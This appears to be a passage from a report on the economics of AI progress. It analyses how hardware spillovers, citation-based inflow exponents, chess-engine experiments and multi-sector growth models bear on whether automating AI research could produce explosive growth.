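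Software can sort citations by purpose. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) did this for 573,126 links among AI papers, with categories such as extending an earlier result, fixing its limitations or disputing it. Human readers fully agreed with the label in about 80% of a sample of 300. Researchers could use such labels to give more weight to the citations that matter most, but the labels still depend on what authors choose to cite.

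Some knowledge never appears in a reference list. Researchers who work together learn how to set up an experiment or recognise a failing one, and they take these skills with them when they change fields. Li and colleagues followed prolific authors as their topics changed and found that more moved into AI from computer networking and information systems than moved the other way. Researchers also moved steadily into AI from statistical physics and molecular biology.

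Work inside companies is harder to trace. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, note that companies such as OpenAI publish mostly through their own channels rather than at conferences. A measure based on conference papers misses what these companies borrow from other fields, unless they describe it in a paper the database covers.

A citation map includes a tool only if somebody has written a paper about it. The paper on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, is among the most cited in machine learning. Researchers rarely cite the chips that run their experiments, so the map would show machine learning taking little from chip design even if faster chips had made most of the progress possible. Economists usually treat computing power as a separate research input.

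A deeper problem is that citation shares can't serve as exponents, because the shares in a row always add up to 100%, however much the field gains from its sources. Suppose two fields each take 30% of their citations from statistics, but total feedback is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. Their inflow exponents for statistics would then be 0.27 and 0.09. Pichler and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that every technology has the same total feedback and that citation shares divide it correctly.

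Citations also show what a field uses now, while the inflow exponent measures how much faster its research would go if the source field advanced further. Machine learning researchers constantly rely on old results in probability theory, and they might keep citing them for decades even if new results did nothing to speed up their work. To estimate the exponent, an economist needs cases where the source field's pace varied over time, and a record of how the receiving field's progress changed afterwards.

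## Separating a field's own returns from borrowed progress

The published estimates of r have no term for outside knowledge, so they count any borrowed progress as the work of the field's own researchers. For AI software, the most important outside source is probably computer hardware, which improved quickly over the years the estimates cover. Nobody has measured the inflow exponent for hardware well, but the knowledge production function gives the size of the error for any assumed value.

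### The size of the error

Let H be the level of hardware technology, and add it to the equation for software:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β) · H^(φ_SH)

The subscripts on the inflow exponent φ_SH mean that software (S) learns from hardware (H). On a balanced growth path, software grows at a constant rate, so the upward push from growing effort and better hardware must equal the downward pull of rising difficulty:

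λ · g_E + φ_SH · g_H = β · g_A

Dividing by β, and writing s for φ_SH/β, gives

g_A = r · g_E + s · g_H

So s is the number of times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of hardware, beyond what its own researchers achieve. Dividing again, by the growth of effort, gives the simple ratio:

g_A / g_E = r + s · (g_H / g_E)

The ratio equals the field's own r only if s is zero or hardware does not improve. Otherwise the ratio is higher than r, because it includes progress borrowed from hardware.

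Suppose that software improves at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year (about 2.7-fold), research effort grows at 0.7 (about twofold) and hardware improves at 0.3 (about 35%). The simple ratio is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If s is 1, hardware contributes 0.3 of the software growth, which leaves 0.7 for the field's own research, so r is 1.0. If s is 2, hardware contributes 0.6, and r is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The same growth rates are therefore consistent with returns well above the threshold of 1, exactly at it or far below it, depending on s.

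The error is larger in fields where effort grows slowly. If s is 2 and r is 0.57, but effort grows at only 0.35 a year, software grows at 0.8 and the simple ratio is 2.3. The researchers are no more productive than before, but hardware now accounts for three quarters of the progress.

It can be hard to count all the research that contributes to a field's progress. One example is lighting, which Bloom and colleagues left out of their study. According to Erdil and colleagues, the price of light had fallen through work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to add up all this work. An economist who counted only the research on bulbs would have credited that research with the gains from better generators.

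### Automated research with a steady inflow

Now suppose that AI does all the software research on a fixed number of chips, so that E = c · A as before. Chip designers elsewhere keep improving hardware at a steady rate. Assume for now that their work helps only by making new algorithms possible, and that the chips running the AI researchers stay the same. Software growth then changes according to

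growth rate of g_A = φ_SH · g_H − (β − λ) · g_A

If r is below 1, β is larger than λ, and growth settles at the rate where the two terms cancel:

g_A = s · g_H / (1 − r)

With s = 2 and r = 0.57, software after automation grows at 0.6/0.43, or 1.4 a year, compared with 1.0 before. It grows faster because research effort then grows as fast as software does, instead of at 0.7 a year.

Growth cannot explode in this case, because the push from hardware stays constant while the pull of rising difficulty strengthens as growth speeds up. For example, λ = 0.4, β = 0.7 and φ_SH = 1.4 give the same r and s, and the push is always 0.42. When software grows at 1.0 a year, the pull is 0.3, so growth speeds up; at 2.0 a year, the pull is 0.6, so growth slows down.

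Counting doublings gives the same answer. Each doubling of hardware directly brings two doublings of software. Those two software doublings also double research effort twice, which brings another 1.14 doublings of software, then 0.65, then 0.37, and so on. The additions shrink because r is below 1, and the total is about 4.7 doublings of software for each doubling of hardware. Hardware doubles every 2.3 years, so software doubles about every six months, at a constant pace.

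If hardware knowledge stopped improving, only the downward pull on software growth would remain. With the same exponents, growth that started at 1.0 a year would fall to 0.25 a year after a decade. Software would have improved about 100-fold over that decade, compared with about 22,000-fold if growth had stayed at 1.0.

The table shows how much depends on s. Every row fits the same record of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

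| s | Own r | Automated research, hardware knowledge still improving | Automated research, hardware knowledge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | Explosive growth | Explosive growth |
| 1 | 1.00 | Growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite | Constant growth |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | Settles at 2.1 a year | Fades |
| 2 | 0.57 | Settles at 1.4 a year | Fades |
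| 3 | 0.14 | Settles at 1.05 a year | Fades |

If the owners also replaced their chips with better ones, the same number of chips could run more AI researchers. With s = 2, growth would then settle at (r + s) · g_H / (1 − r), or 1.8 a year. It would explode only if the inflow itself sped up, for instance because better software accelerated chip design. Davidson and colleagues model this kind of two-way feedback.

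### Hardware as knowledge and hardware as purchased computing

Hardware helps software research in two ways, and economists have to correct for each differently. The first is the inflow of knowledge described above, in which better hardware opens up new algorithms. Epoch AI suggests this as one possible explanation for why hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. Partly because software progress may depend on hardware in this way, Epoch AI does not regard its own estimates of r as strong evidence for explosive growth.

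The other way is through the computing power that companies buy for experiments. That computing power belongs in E, where Ho and Whitfill weighted it by its share of research spending. The inflow of knowledge has no such share, because companies do not pay separately for the ideas that new hardware makes possible.

The two corrections can lead to different forecasts from the same record. Suppose again that software grows at 1.0 a year and research staff at 0.7, but no knowledge flows in from outside. Instead, computing for experiments grows at 1.3 a year and counts for half of research effort. Total effort then grows at 1.0, so r is 1.0. If AI takes over the research on a fixed number of unchanged chips, computing for experiments stops growing. Only the labour half of effort rises with software, so the figure to compare with 1 is 0.5, and growth fades. If knowledge had flowed in instead,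 with s = 2, growth would have settled at 1.4 a year, because chip designers elsewhere would have kept supplying ideas.

An economist who makes both corrections could count some progress twice. If computing for experiments grows at 1.3 a year, better chips might supply 0.3 of this and higher spending the rest. E already includes that 0.3, so any further deduction for hardware should cover only the new algorithms that better chips made possible, not the cheaper experiments.

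### Chess programs on old and new computers

Computer chess provides some evidence on how much software progress depends on hardware, because anyone can still run old programs on any amount of computing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment on this. He wanted to know how quickly software might improve if research on it expanded greatly, so he needed to separate general improvements in software from those that only adapted it to bigger computers.

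Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on a computer of its time, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. Suppose the new program can win the first match with 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program would need 10,000 times the modern computer's power to keep up in the second. Software has then improved 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting to bigger computers.

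Hippke, who had already run part of this experiment, published more results within days in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He gave Stockfish 8 less and less computing power and worked out when an ordinary home computer could have supplied each amount. The program could examine about 71 million positions a second on a 2021 processor and about 6,200 on one from 1995. Stockfish 8, normally rated about 3,400 Elo, still reached about 3,000 with the computing power of 1997. By one estimate from his data, modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. That 50-fold gain over twenty years is about 22% a year.

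For the second match, Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tried Rebel 6.0, a version of one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how far behind it was. He then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, a gain of about 54% a year.

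Over the same eight years, home computers became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Hippke found that this speedup closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap between the two versions, and he attributed the rest to better software. The range is wide because the gap was 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests of new versions against old ones, but 379 on a list that compares many different programs.

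Measured progress was therefore more than twice as fast on modern computers as on old ones. Adaptation to bigger computers would produce this pattern, but the two figures come from different programs and different years, and Stockfish 13 includes the neural network added in 2020. Hippke also tested the two Stockfish versions only in games of 30 seconds or less. A cleaner test would be to run Stockfish 13 with less and less computing power until it only matched Stockfish 3.

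Running a new program on an old computer also leaves out the computing needed to develop the program. In a reply to Christiano's post, one reader pointed out that the strongest programs for games like chess and go use neural networks that nobody could have trained on the computers of twenty years earlier. Once trained, a network can run on very little computing power. The go program KataGo, running on a single processor core and barely searching ahead, plays at a high amateur level that older programs could not reach even on large clusters. Christiano had anticipated this problem and preferred to exclude any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old programmers had available, because including it could greatly overstate the returns to human research.

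### Gains that appear only on large computers

In language models, the gains from new algorithms seem to depend heavily on the scale of computing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the changes behind an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the computing. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

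Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design that processes text one step at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more computing. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77 times. The gains from component changes made after 2017 hardly depended on scale.

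A correction to the balance between model size and training data also brought larger gains on larger computers. For the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from correcting the balance between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from all the other changes they counted

Together these come to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or a continuous growth rate of 0.74 a year over eleven years. For a small training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, or 0.27 a year. If effort grew at 0.7 a year, as in the earlier example, the simple ratio would be 1.05 at the large scale and 0.39 at the small one.

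Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers discovered nothing new but kept increasing their computing as they have in the past, modern Transformers would still appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but would show no progress compared with a slightly older Transformer.

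This effect differs from the inflow in the equation because computing here raises the value of an old discovery rather than helping researchers make a new one. An economist can remove the effect by measuring all the algorithms at one fixed scale. At the scale of 2023, most of the gain would have come with the Transformer's arrival in 2017, and the other changes together would have added only about tenfold.

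The growth in computing used for training also comes mostly from spending. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while Moore's law would give about 1.4-fold. Anyone who forecasts that this growth will continue is therefore mainly assuming that companies will keep buying more chips.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The largest estimate extrapolates a trend from small models to training runs with more than a million times the computing of the smallest runs in the fit. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may have improved a good deal, and their study ends before the recent gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length. The finding that the gap widens with scale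 is better supported than the figure of 352.

### Whether software could adapt to fixed hardware

Software could keep improving with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers would start designing for the chips they had. Past tests on old hardware may understate how well this could work. Christiano notes that his first match understates it to the extent that people stopped improving chess software for small computers. Stockfish 8 needed far less computing than the programs of the 1990s even though its developers were aiming at much faster machines.

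Image recognition offers similar evidence. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), from OpenAI, found that the computing needed to train a system to match AlexNet, from 2012, halved every 16 months. Progress at this fixed level, which was far behind the best by 2019, was slower than the 9-month doubling estimated for computer vision as a whole, but still substantial.

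An AI company whose stock of chips stopped growing today would also start with far more computing power than these tests used. It could still train very large models and use any algorithm that works at that scale. If nobody has yet found the best algorithms for that scale, many improvements may remain, and the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at 10^16 operations would be a poor guide to what the company could achieve.

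These replies show that better software can run well on old hardware, but not that researchers could have developed it using only that hardware. The people who reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet had faster computers every year. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments and prove useful only in large ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer large experiments than one that kept expanding, and it could not test ideas that needed a bigger computer than it had.

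Matching an old result may also be easier than extending what AI can do. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, lists this among the limits of measuring software progress as a single multiple of computing power. If so, the AlexNet figure overstates how quickly the most advanced systems would improve on fixed chips. On balance, the evidence suggests that progress would slow without stopping, but does not give a value for s.

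### What data would identify s

The ordinary historical record cannot provide this value because software, research effort and hardware have all grown together. For the same reason, Erdil and colleagues could not separate λ from β in the US record.

An economist therefore needs a period when hardware progress changed for reasons unrelated to software. Suppose hardware growth falls from 0.3 to 0.1 a year while research effort keeps growing at 0.7. In the long run, software growth falls from 1.0 to 0.8 if s is 1, and to 0.6 if s is 2. With β = 0.7 and s = 2, half of the fall takes a little over a year, so a brief hardware slowdown would do little to distinguish the two values of s.

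Export limits on advanced chips are one possible source of such data. An economist could compare companies that lost access with similar companies elsewhere, before and after the limits began. But a company that cannot buy the newest chips can still copy published algorithms that others developed on them, so its software may keep improving even though its own research has slowed. The comparison would therefore have to count only each company's own discoveries. Even then, it would mainly show the effect of purchased computing.

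Chip shortages have a similar limitation. Knowledge of chip design keeps advancing while companies wait for deliveries, so a slowdown in software would again suggest that software progress depends on purchased computing. Shortages are also most likely when interest in AI is rising and companies are hiring more researchers, and the extra hiring could hide the slowdown. A factory fire or an earthquake would be a better test because it would reduce chip supply without changing how promising software research looked.

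To measure the inflow of knowledge, an economist needs a field cut off from the source of that knowledge. If hardware growth is zero, the term s · g_H disappears, and on a balanced path the simple ratio equals the field's own r. Programmers who write for a machine that never changes come close to this. Christiano would have preferred to test a chess program from a team that had kept working on very small computers, had one existed. Comparing that team's progress per unit of effort with that of teams that got faster machines each year would give an estimate of s. The team would also have to develop its program on the old machines and avoid borrowing ideas that others had found on new ones.

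## Combining several fields into one growth model

The calculations so far assumed that hardware improves at a steady rate, whatever happens in software. But chip designers use software to lay out and test their chips, so each field can speed up the other, and two fields that would each slow down alone might sustain each other's progress. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition under which such links between fields, together with automation, make growth explosive.

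### Two fields that help each other

Give software (S) and hardware (H) one equation each, and let each learn from the other:

growth rate of S = θ_S · E_S^(λ_S) · S^(−β_S) · H^(φ_SH)

growth rate of H = θ_H · E_H^(λ_H) · H^(−β_H) · S^(φ_HS)

Suppose that the number of researchers in both fields stays constant and that both βs are positive, so neither field could keep up its growth alone. Software growth speeds up only if the push from hardware, φ_SH · g_H, exceeds the drag of rising difficulty, β_S · g_S. Hardware growth speeds up only if φ_HS · g_S exceeds β_H · g_H. Both can happen together only if

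φ_SH · φ_HS > β_S · β_H

For example, let β_S be 1, β_H be 0.5 and φ_SH be 0.8. Software then speeds up only while hardware grows more than 1.25 times as fast as software. If φ_HS is 0.5, hardware speeds up only while it grows more slowly than software. No pair of growth rates meets both requirements, so growth fades. If φ_HS is 0.75, hardware speeds up as long as it grows less than 1.5 times as fast as software. Any ratio of hardware growth to software growth between 1.25 and 1.5 then meets both requirements, and growth explodes. The product φ_SH · φ_HS is 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, while β_S · β_H is 0.5 in both, so growth fades when the first product is smaller and explodes when it is larger.

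Dividing the condition by β_S · β_H gives s_SH · s_HS > 1, which is easier to follow in doublings. Whether φ_HS is 0.5 or 0.75, a doubling of hardware eventually brings 0.8 doublings of software. When φ_HS is 0.5, those software doublings bring 0.8 further doublings of hardware, so the effect shrinks with each cycle. When φ_HS is 0.75, they bring 1.2, so the effect grows.

Crossing the line need not change growth quickly. Suppose software starts growing at 5% a year and hardware at the matching rate for each case. In the fading case, software growth takes 260 years to fall to 2.5%. In the explosive case, it takes 130 years to reach 10% and becomes infinite after another 130. These times are inversely proportional to the initial growth rate. If software initially tripled every year, growth in the explosive case would become infinite in about 12 years.

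Links too weak to cause an explosion can still raise growth a great deal. In the fading case, suppose growing research effort would sustain growth of 1% a year in each field without the links. Adding the links raises growth to 9% a year in software and 10% in hardware.

### Many fields

With more than two fields, we can arrange the values of s in a table, or matrix. Each row is a field that receives knowledge, and each column is a field that supplies it. The numbers below are invented.

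| Doublings gained by | Per doubling of software | Per doubling of hardware | Per doubling of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hardware | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If all three fields double once, each then gains 0.6 doublings from each of the other two, or 1.2 in total. Those lead to 1.44 more, then 1.73, and so on, so growth explodes. Checking the fields two at a time would miss this, because the product for any pair is only 0.36, which is less than 1.

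Links between real fields differ in strength, so the mix of gains across fields changes at first. In a connected network, the mix usually settles after enough rounds, and each round of gains is then a fixed multiple of the one before. That multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1.2 here. In the two-field examples, it is the square root of s_SH · s_HS (0.89 and 1.10), because an effect needs two rounds to return to the field where it started.

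An appendix to Liu and Ma's study of patent networks gives the three possible outcomes:

- If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the rounds shrink. Growth lasts only if research effort keeps growing.
- If it equals 1, a constant number of researchers sustains constant percentage growth.
- If it is above 1, growth is explosive even with a constant number of researchers.

Liu and Ma's matrix also contains each sector's own feedback exponent, so its largest eigenvalue is usually different, but that eigenvalue crosses 1 at the same point.

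Spillovers between fields affect the eigenvalue only when they form a loop. If statistics supplied ideas to AI but received none from it, directly or through other fields, its contribution could speed up AI research without making growth explosive.

### Models that keep growth balanced

Earlier models with several research fields mostly ruled out explosive growth by assumption. In the main version of their model, Liu and Ma assume that each sector's feedback and inflow exponents add up to exactly 1. If every sector's knowledge doubles, each scientist produces twice as much new knowledge, which is the same percentage of the larger stock. The largest eigenvalue is therefore always 1, and growth stays constant if the number of scientists is fixed.

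This assumption suits Liu and Ma's question of how a country should divide its scientists among sectors. They find that putting more scientists into sectors that many others build on, such as semiconductors, raises long-run growth. The assumption also lets them use citation shares as exponents, because shares always add up to 1. Pichler and colleagues estimated the sum of the exponents from patents instead of fixing it at 1, and got 0.85 to 0.94.

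Liu and Ma's appendix also lets the totals differ between sectors by making each exponent proportional to the number of citations rather than the share of citations. The largest eigenvalue then depends on the constant of proportionality, which cannot be inferred from citations. Citation data therefore give the relative strength of the links, but not whether the network as a whole is above or below the threshold.

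Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, keep growth balanced by limiting the returns to research. Their research uses capital as well as labour, and better technology makes capital cheaper, so their model has a feedback loop even without AI. In the version without knowledge flows between industries, growth is balanced if

r < (1 − α)/α

where α is capital's exponent in production and r is a weighted average over the industries that make capital goods. If α is one third, the average must be below 2. A single industry can exceed the limit, as chips would with an r of 5, provided that the others bring the average down. The rate of balanced growth then depends on population growth, as in Jones's model.

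Ngai and Samaniego's *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (2011) attributes most of the difference in productivity growth between industries to conditions of research such as knowledge spillovers and diminishing returns. The 2008 version used patent citations and found that knowledge flows were fairly weak between industries but large between companies in the same industry. If this holds for the fields around AI, direct knowledge flows between them may add little to the feedback loop. But when industries are defined broadly, many flows between fields are counted as flows within one industry, and an average over industries is weak evidence about software and chips in particular.

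### How automation links the fields

In these models, people do the research. Once AI does some of it, fields that share no ideas can still affect one another, because progress in each can increase the supply of AI workers or make them more productive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, set out a version of their model that they could calibrate. The talk begins with a claim from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* that automating AI research would be enough to start intense feedback loops. To test the claim, they split AI labour into three factors:

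AI labour = software quality × number of chips × computing per chip

AI then takes over a fraction f of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest:

effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) · (AI labour)^f

The model has four sectors. One produces goods and services, and the other three research software, hardware and economy-wide technology (A). Output depends on A, effective labour and capital, with exponents of 1, 1 − α and α. People reinvest part of the output in capital and chips.

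To find the condition for explosive growth, double AI labour and follow the effects until they return to AI labour:

1. Effective labour in software research rises by f_S doublings, so software eventually improves by f_S · r_S doublings.
2. In the same way, computing per chip improves by f_H · r_H doublings and economy-wide technology by f_A · r_A.
3. More AI labour in production and better technology raise output by (1 − α) · f_Y + f_A · r_A doublings. Reinvesting part of this in capital raises output again, which multiplies the total gain by 1/(1 − α). Output therefore rises by f_Y + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) doublings.
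4. Spending on chips rises in proportion to output, so the number of chips rises by the same number of doublings.

AI labour is the product of software, chips and computing per chip, so their doublings add up. Growth is explosive if the original doubling leads to more than one further doubling:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1

Without automation, every term is zero and growth is balanced. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the condition becomes r_S > 1, the same threshold as for one field with a fixed stock of chips.

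### How much automation an explosion would take

The calibration takes r as about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the whole economy, from the estimates described earlier. Labour's exponent, 1 − α, is 0.6. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

The table shows the share of tasks that AI would have to take over in each case.

| Sectors that AI automates | Share of tasks needed |
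|---|---|
| All four, equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Production only | Just short of an explosion even at 100% |
| Economy-wide research only | Not enough even at 100% |

Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore borderline in this model. With r_S at about 1, fully automating software research brings growth almost exactly to the threshold for acceleration, and a little automation in other fields pushes it past that threshold.

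Hardware research matters most because its returns are so high. By the condition above, automating a hardware research task counts five times as much as automating a production task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, but these values do not reproduce that figure.

Growth also rises well before the threshold is reached. Below it, each doubling of AI labour leads to a shrinking series of further doublings. Counting the first, these add up to 1/(1 − x), where x is the left side of the condition. The total is 2 when x is 0.5, 4 when x is 0.75 and 10 when x is 0.9. In the column, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

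The thresholds do not indicate how soon an explosion would come. According to the column, output could take many decades to reach infinity if the feedback is barely strong enough. But in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors. The left side of the condition is then about 1.33, of which hardware research contributes 0.25.

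The simulation takes years instead of centuries partly because AI progress is already fast when it begins. The column cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year.

### How well the numbers hold up

The next table changes one value at a time. The last column gives the left side of the condition for the simulation's mix of full automation in software research and 5% elsewhere.

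| Values used | Equal automation needed | Left side for the simulation's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13.3% | 1.33 |
| r_S = 0.825 | 13.6% | 1.15 |
| r_S = 1.3 | 12.8% | 1.63 |
| r_H = 2.5 | 19.9% | 1.20 |
| r_H = 1 | 28.3% | 1.13 |
| r_A = 0 | 14.3% | 1.30 |

The two alternative values for software come from the 2025 talk, which gives 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. The figure of about 1 lies between them. None of this evidence comes from the large language models that now do AI research. The choice of value hardly affects the threshold for equal automation, but it matters if AI automates only software research. In that case, automating 77% of the tasks is enough if the value is 1.3, but even full automation isn't enough if it is 0.825.

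The 13% threshold depends much more on hardware. The estimate of r = 5 for hardware measures progress by the number of transistors on a chip, but the model needs the amount of computing that AI systems get from each chip. If each doubling of transistors brought only half a doubling of useful computing, r_H would be 2.5 and the threshold would rise to about 20%. The estimate also uses data from 1971 to 2014, and chip research may have lower returns as designers approach physical limits.

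The economy-wide figure is based partly on US productivity growth that came from better computers and software, which the model counts separately. An r_A for the rest of technology would need to leave out both those gains and the research behind them. But this term is small, so removing it altogether raises the threshold for equal automation only from 13.3% to 14.3%.

Research in the calibrated model also uses only labour, whereas AI companies need computing for experiments. Suppose computing accounts for two thirds of software research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and that researchers can partly compensate for missing experiments. In the simulation's mix, doubling AI labour then raises software research effort by only 0.55 doublings, including the extra experiments that new and better chips allow. The left side falls from 1.33 to 0.88, so growth would no longer explode.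 Leaving out experiments therefore affects this scenario more than any change in the table.

It is also hard to tell how close AI is to these thresholds, because nobody has a good measure of the share of tasks it does. Cunningham and colleagues use the same general framework without relying on task shares. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and calculate how much a one-point rise would have to increase research productivity for progress to accelerate on its own. If the return to research is about 1, the required increase is 15%. They use reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

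By this calculation, the software loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs if the stock of chips is held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, but they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

Their threshold may also be too low. They got a return of 1 by assuming that research effort and software efficiency both triple every year. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than they assumed and efficiency is not, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

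### Bottlenecks

In the formula for effective labour, additional AI labour can always make up for a fixed amount of human labour, so effective labour has no upper limit. If AI does 13% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises effective labour about 2.5-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it sixfold.

Suppose instead that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI did 13% of the work instantly and at no cost, people could concentrate on the other 87%, and the project would go only about 15% faster. Adding more AI labour would not speed it up further.

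Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in the column that they assumed no such bottlenecks when calculating their 13% figure, though they believe bottlenecks are important to AI's economic effects. They cite work by Jones and Tonetti on how bottlenecks would cause growth to gradually slow. As AI labour becomes abundant, the tasks that only people can do increasingly limit output, so each further increase in AI labour adds less.

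They reply that AI may keep taking over new tasks, and show that growth can still be explosive if it does so fast enough. With fixed proportions, automating half the tasks makes a project up to twice as fast, automating 90% up to ten times as fast, and automating 99% up to a hundred times as fast. Halving the share of tasks left to humans every year would therefore double the speed every year. For growth to keep accelerating, the share would have to halve in less and less time.

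That is the extreme case. The more easily AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, the less quickly new tasks need to be automated for an explosion to occur. Davidson and colleagues' result shows that bottlenecks do not make an explosion impossible, and in the column they call their overall conclusion "a statement about possibility". The result does not show whether automation would move fast enough.

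Bottlenecks can also arise within software. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two processes, where AI research can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computing, making the first process a hundred times as efficient nearly doubles the efficiency of the whole system. A further hundredfold improvement adds about 1%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the second process. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

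Some improvements also have a limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

### How inflows can hide an explosion or exaggerate one

Davidson and colleagues' general model includes direct inflows of knowledge, but the calibrated version in the 2025 talk sets them to zero, so its sectors affect one another only through AI labour and output. As the example with software, hardware and mathematics showed, a model without inflows can fail to predict an explosion. But inflows also inflate the returns measured from a field's own record, which can make an explosion look more likely than it is.

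Both errors can occur in the same calculation. If software learns directly from hardware, its own r_S is lower than the measured value, which weakens the loop. But automating hardware research would now improve software as well as chips, which strengthens the loop. Adding this link gives

f_Y + f_S · r_S + (1 + s_SH) · f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1 − α) > 1

The table assumes that the measured return for software is 1. As in the earlier example, hardware improves at 0.3 a year and software research effort grows at 0.7. Each doubling of research effort therefore comes with 0.43 doublings of hardware, and software's own r is 1 − 0.43 · s_SH. The other returns are unchanged.

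| s_SH | Software's own r | Equal automation needed | Left side, all software research automated and nothing else | Left side, simulation's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 13% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 8% | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 6% | 0.14 | 0.97 |

If AI automates every sector equally, a stronger inflow lowers the threshold for an explosion from 13% to 6%, because automating hardware research brings much larger gains. If AI automates only software research, a stronger inflow makes an explosion harder to reach, because software gets no extra benefit from hardware and its own returns are lower than they seemed.

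The simulation's mix lies between these cases but behaves more like software alone, because only 5% of hardware research is automated. When s_SH is 2, the left side falls just below 1 and growth no longer explodes. At these growth rates, ignoring the inflow understates the loop's strength if the automated share of hardware research is more than about 9% of the automated share of software research, and overstates it if the share is less than that.

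## Deciding which level fits AI software

Inflows can make an explosion harder or easier to reach, depending on what AI automates. Before comparing r with 1, one therefore has to decide whether r should cover AI software alone, the whole economy, or software together with the fields that supply it.

### Three candidate figures

Forethought relies mainly on software's own record, since software research is the work that AI companies are automating. The record shows how much progress each increase in human research effort has brought. The same relationship should apply if AI systems replace the researchers, so economists can estimate r before automation happens.

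The easy ideas might run out soon after that. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, but doubts that this limit lies just above human ability. Humans were the first animals on Earth capable of science, but they are not necessarily the most intelligent ones possible. AI systems that can take over AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to make training more efficient.

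The argument for an economy-wide figure starts with selection bias. People study AI software because it has done so well, and a field's best years may be a poor guide to its later ones. Fields can also differ greatly. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the classes had hardly improved over several decades on problems with large amounts of data. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter took less than a year to double.

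Forethought divides the median improvement, 28% a year, by the growth of computer programming in the US, about 7% a year, and gets an r of about 4. It tells readers to treat this estimate very cautiously. Half the classes of algorithm barely improved, and the median is only just above them, so a slightly different sample could have given an r close to zero.

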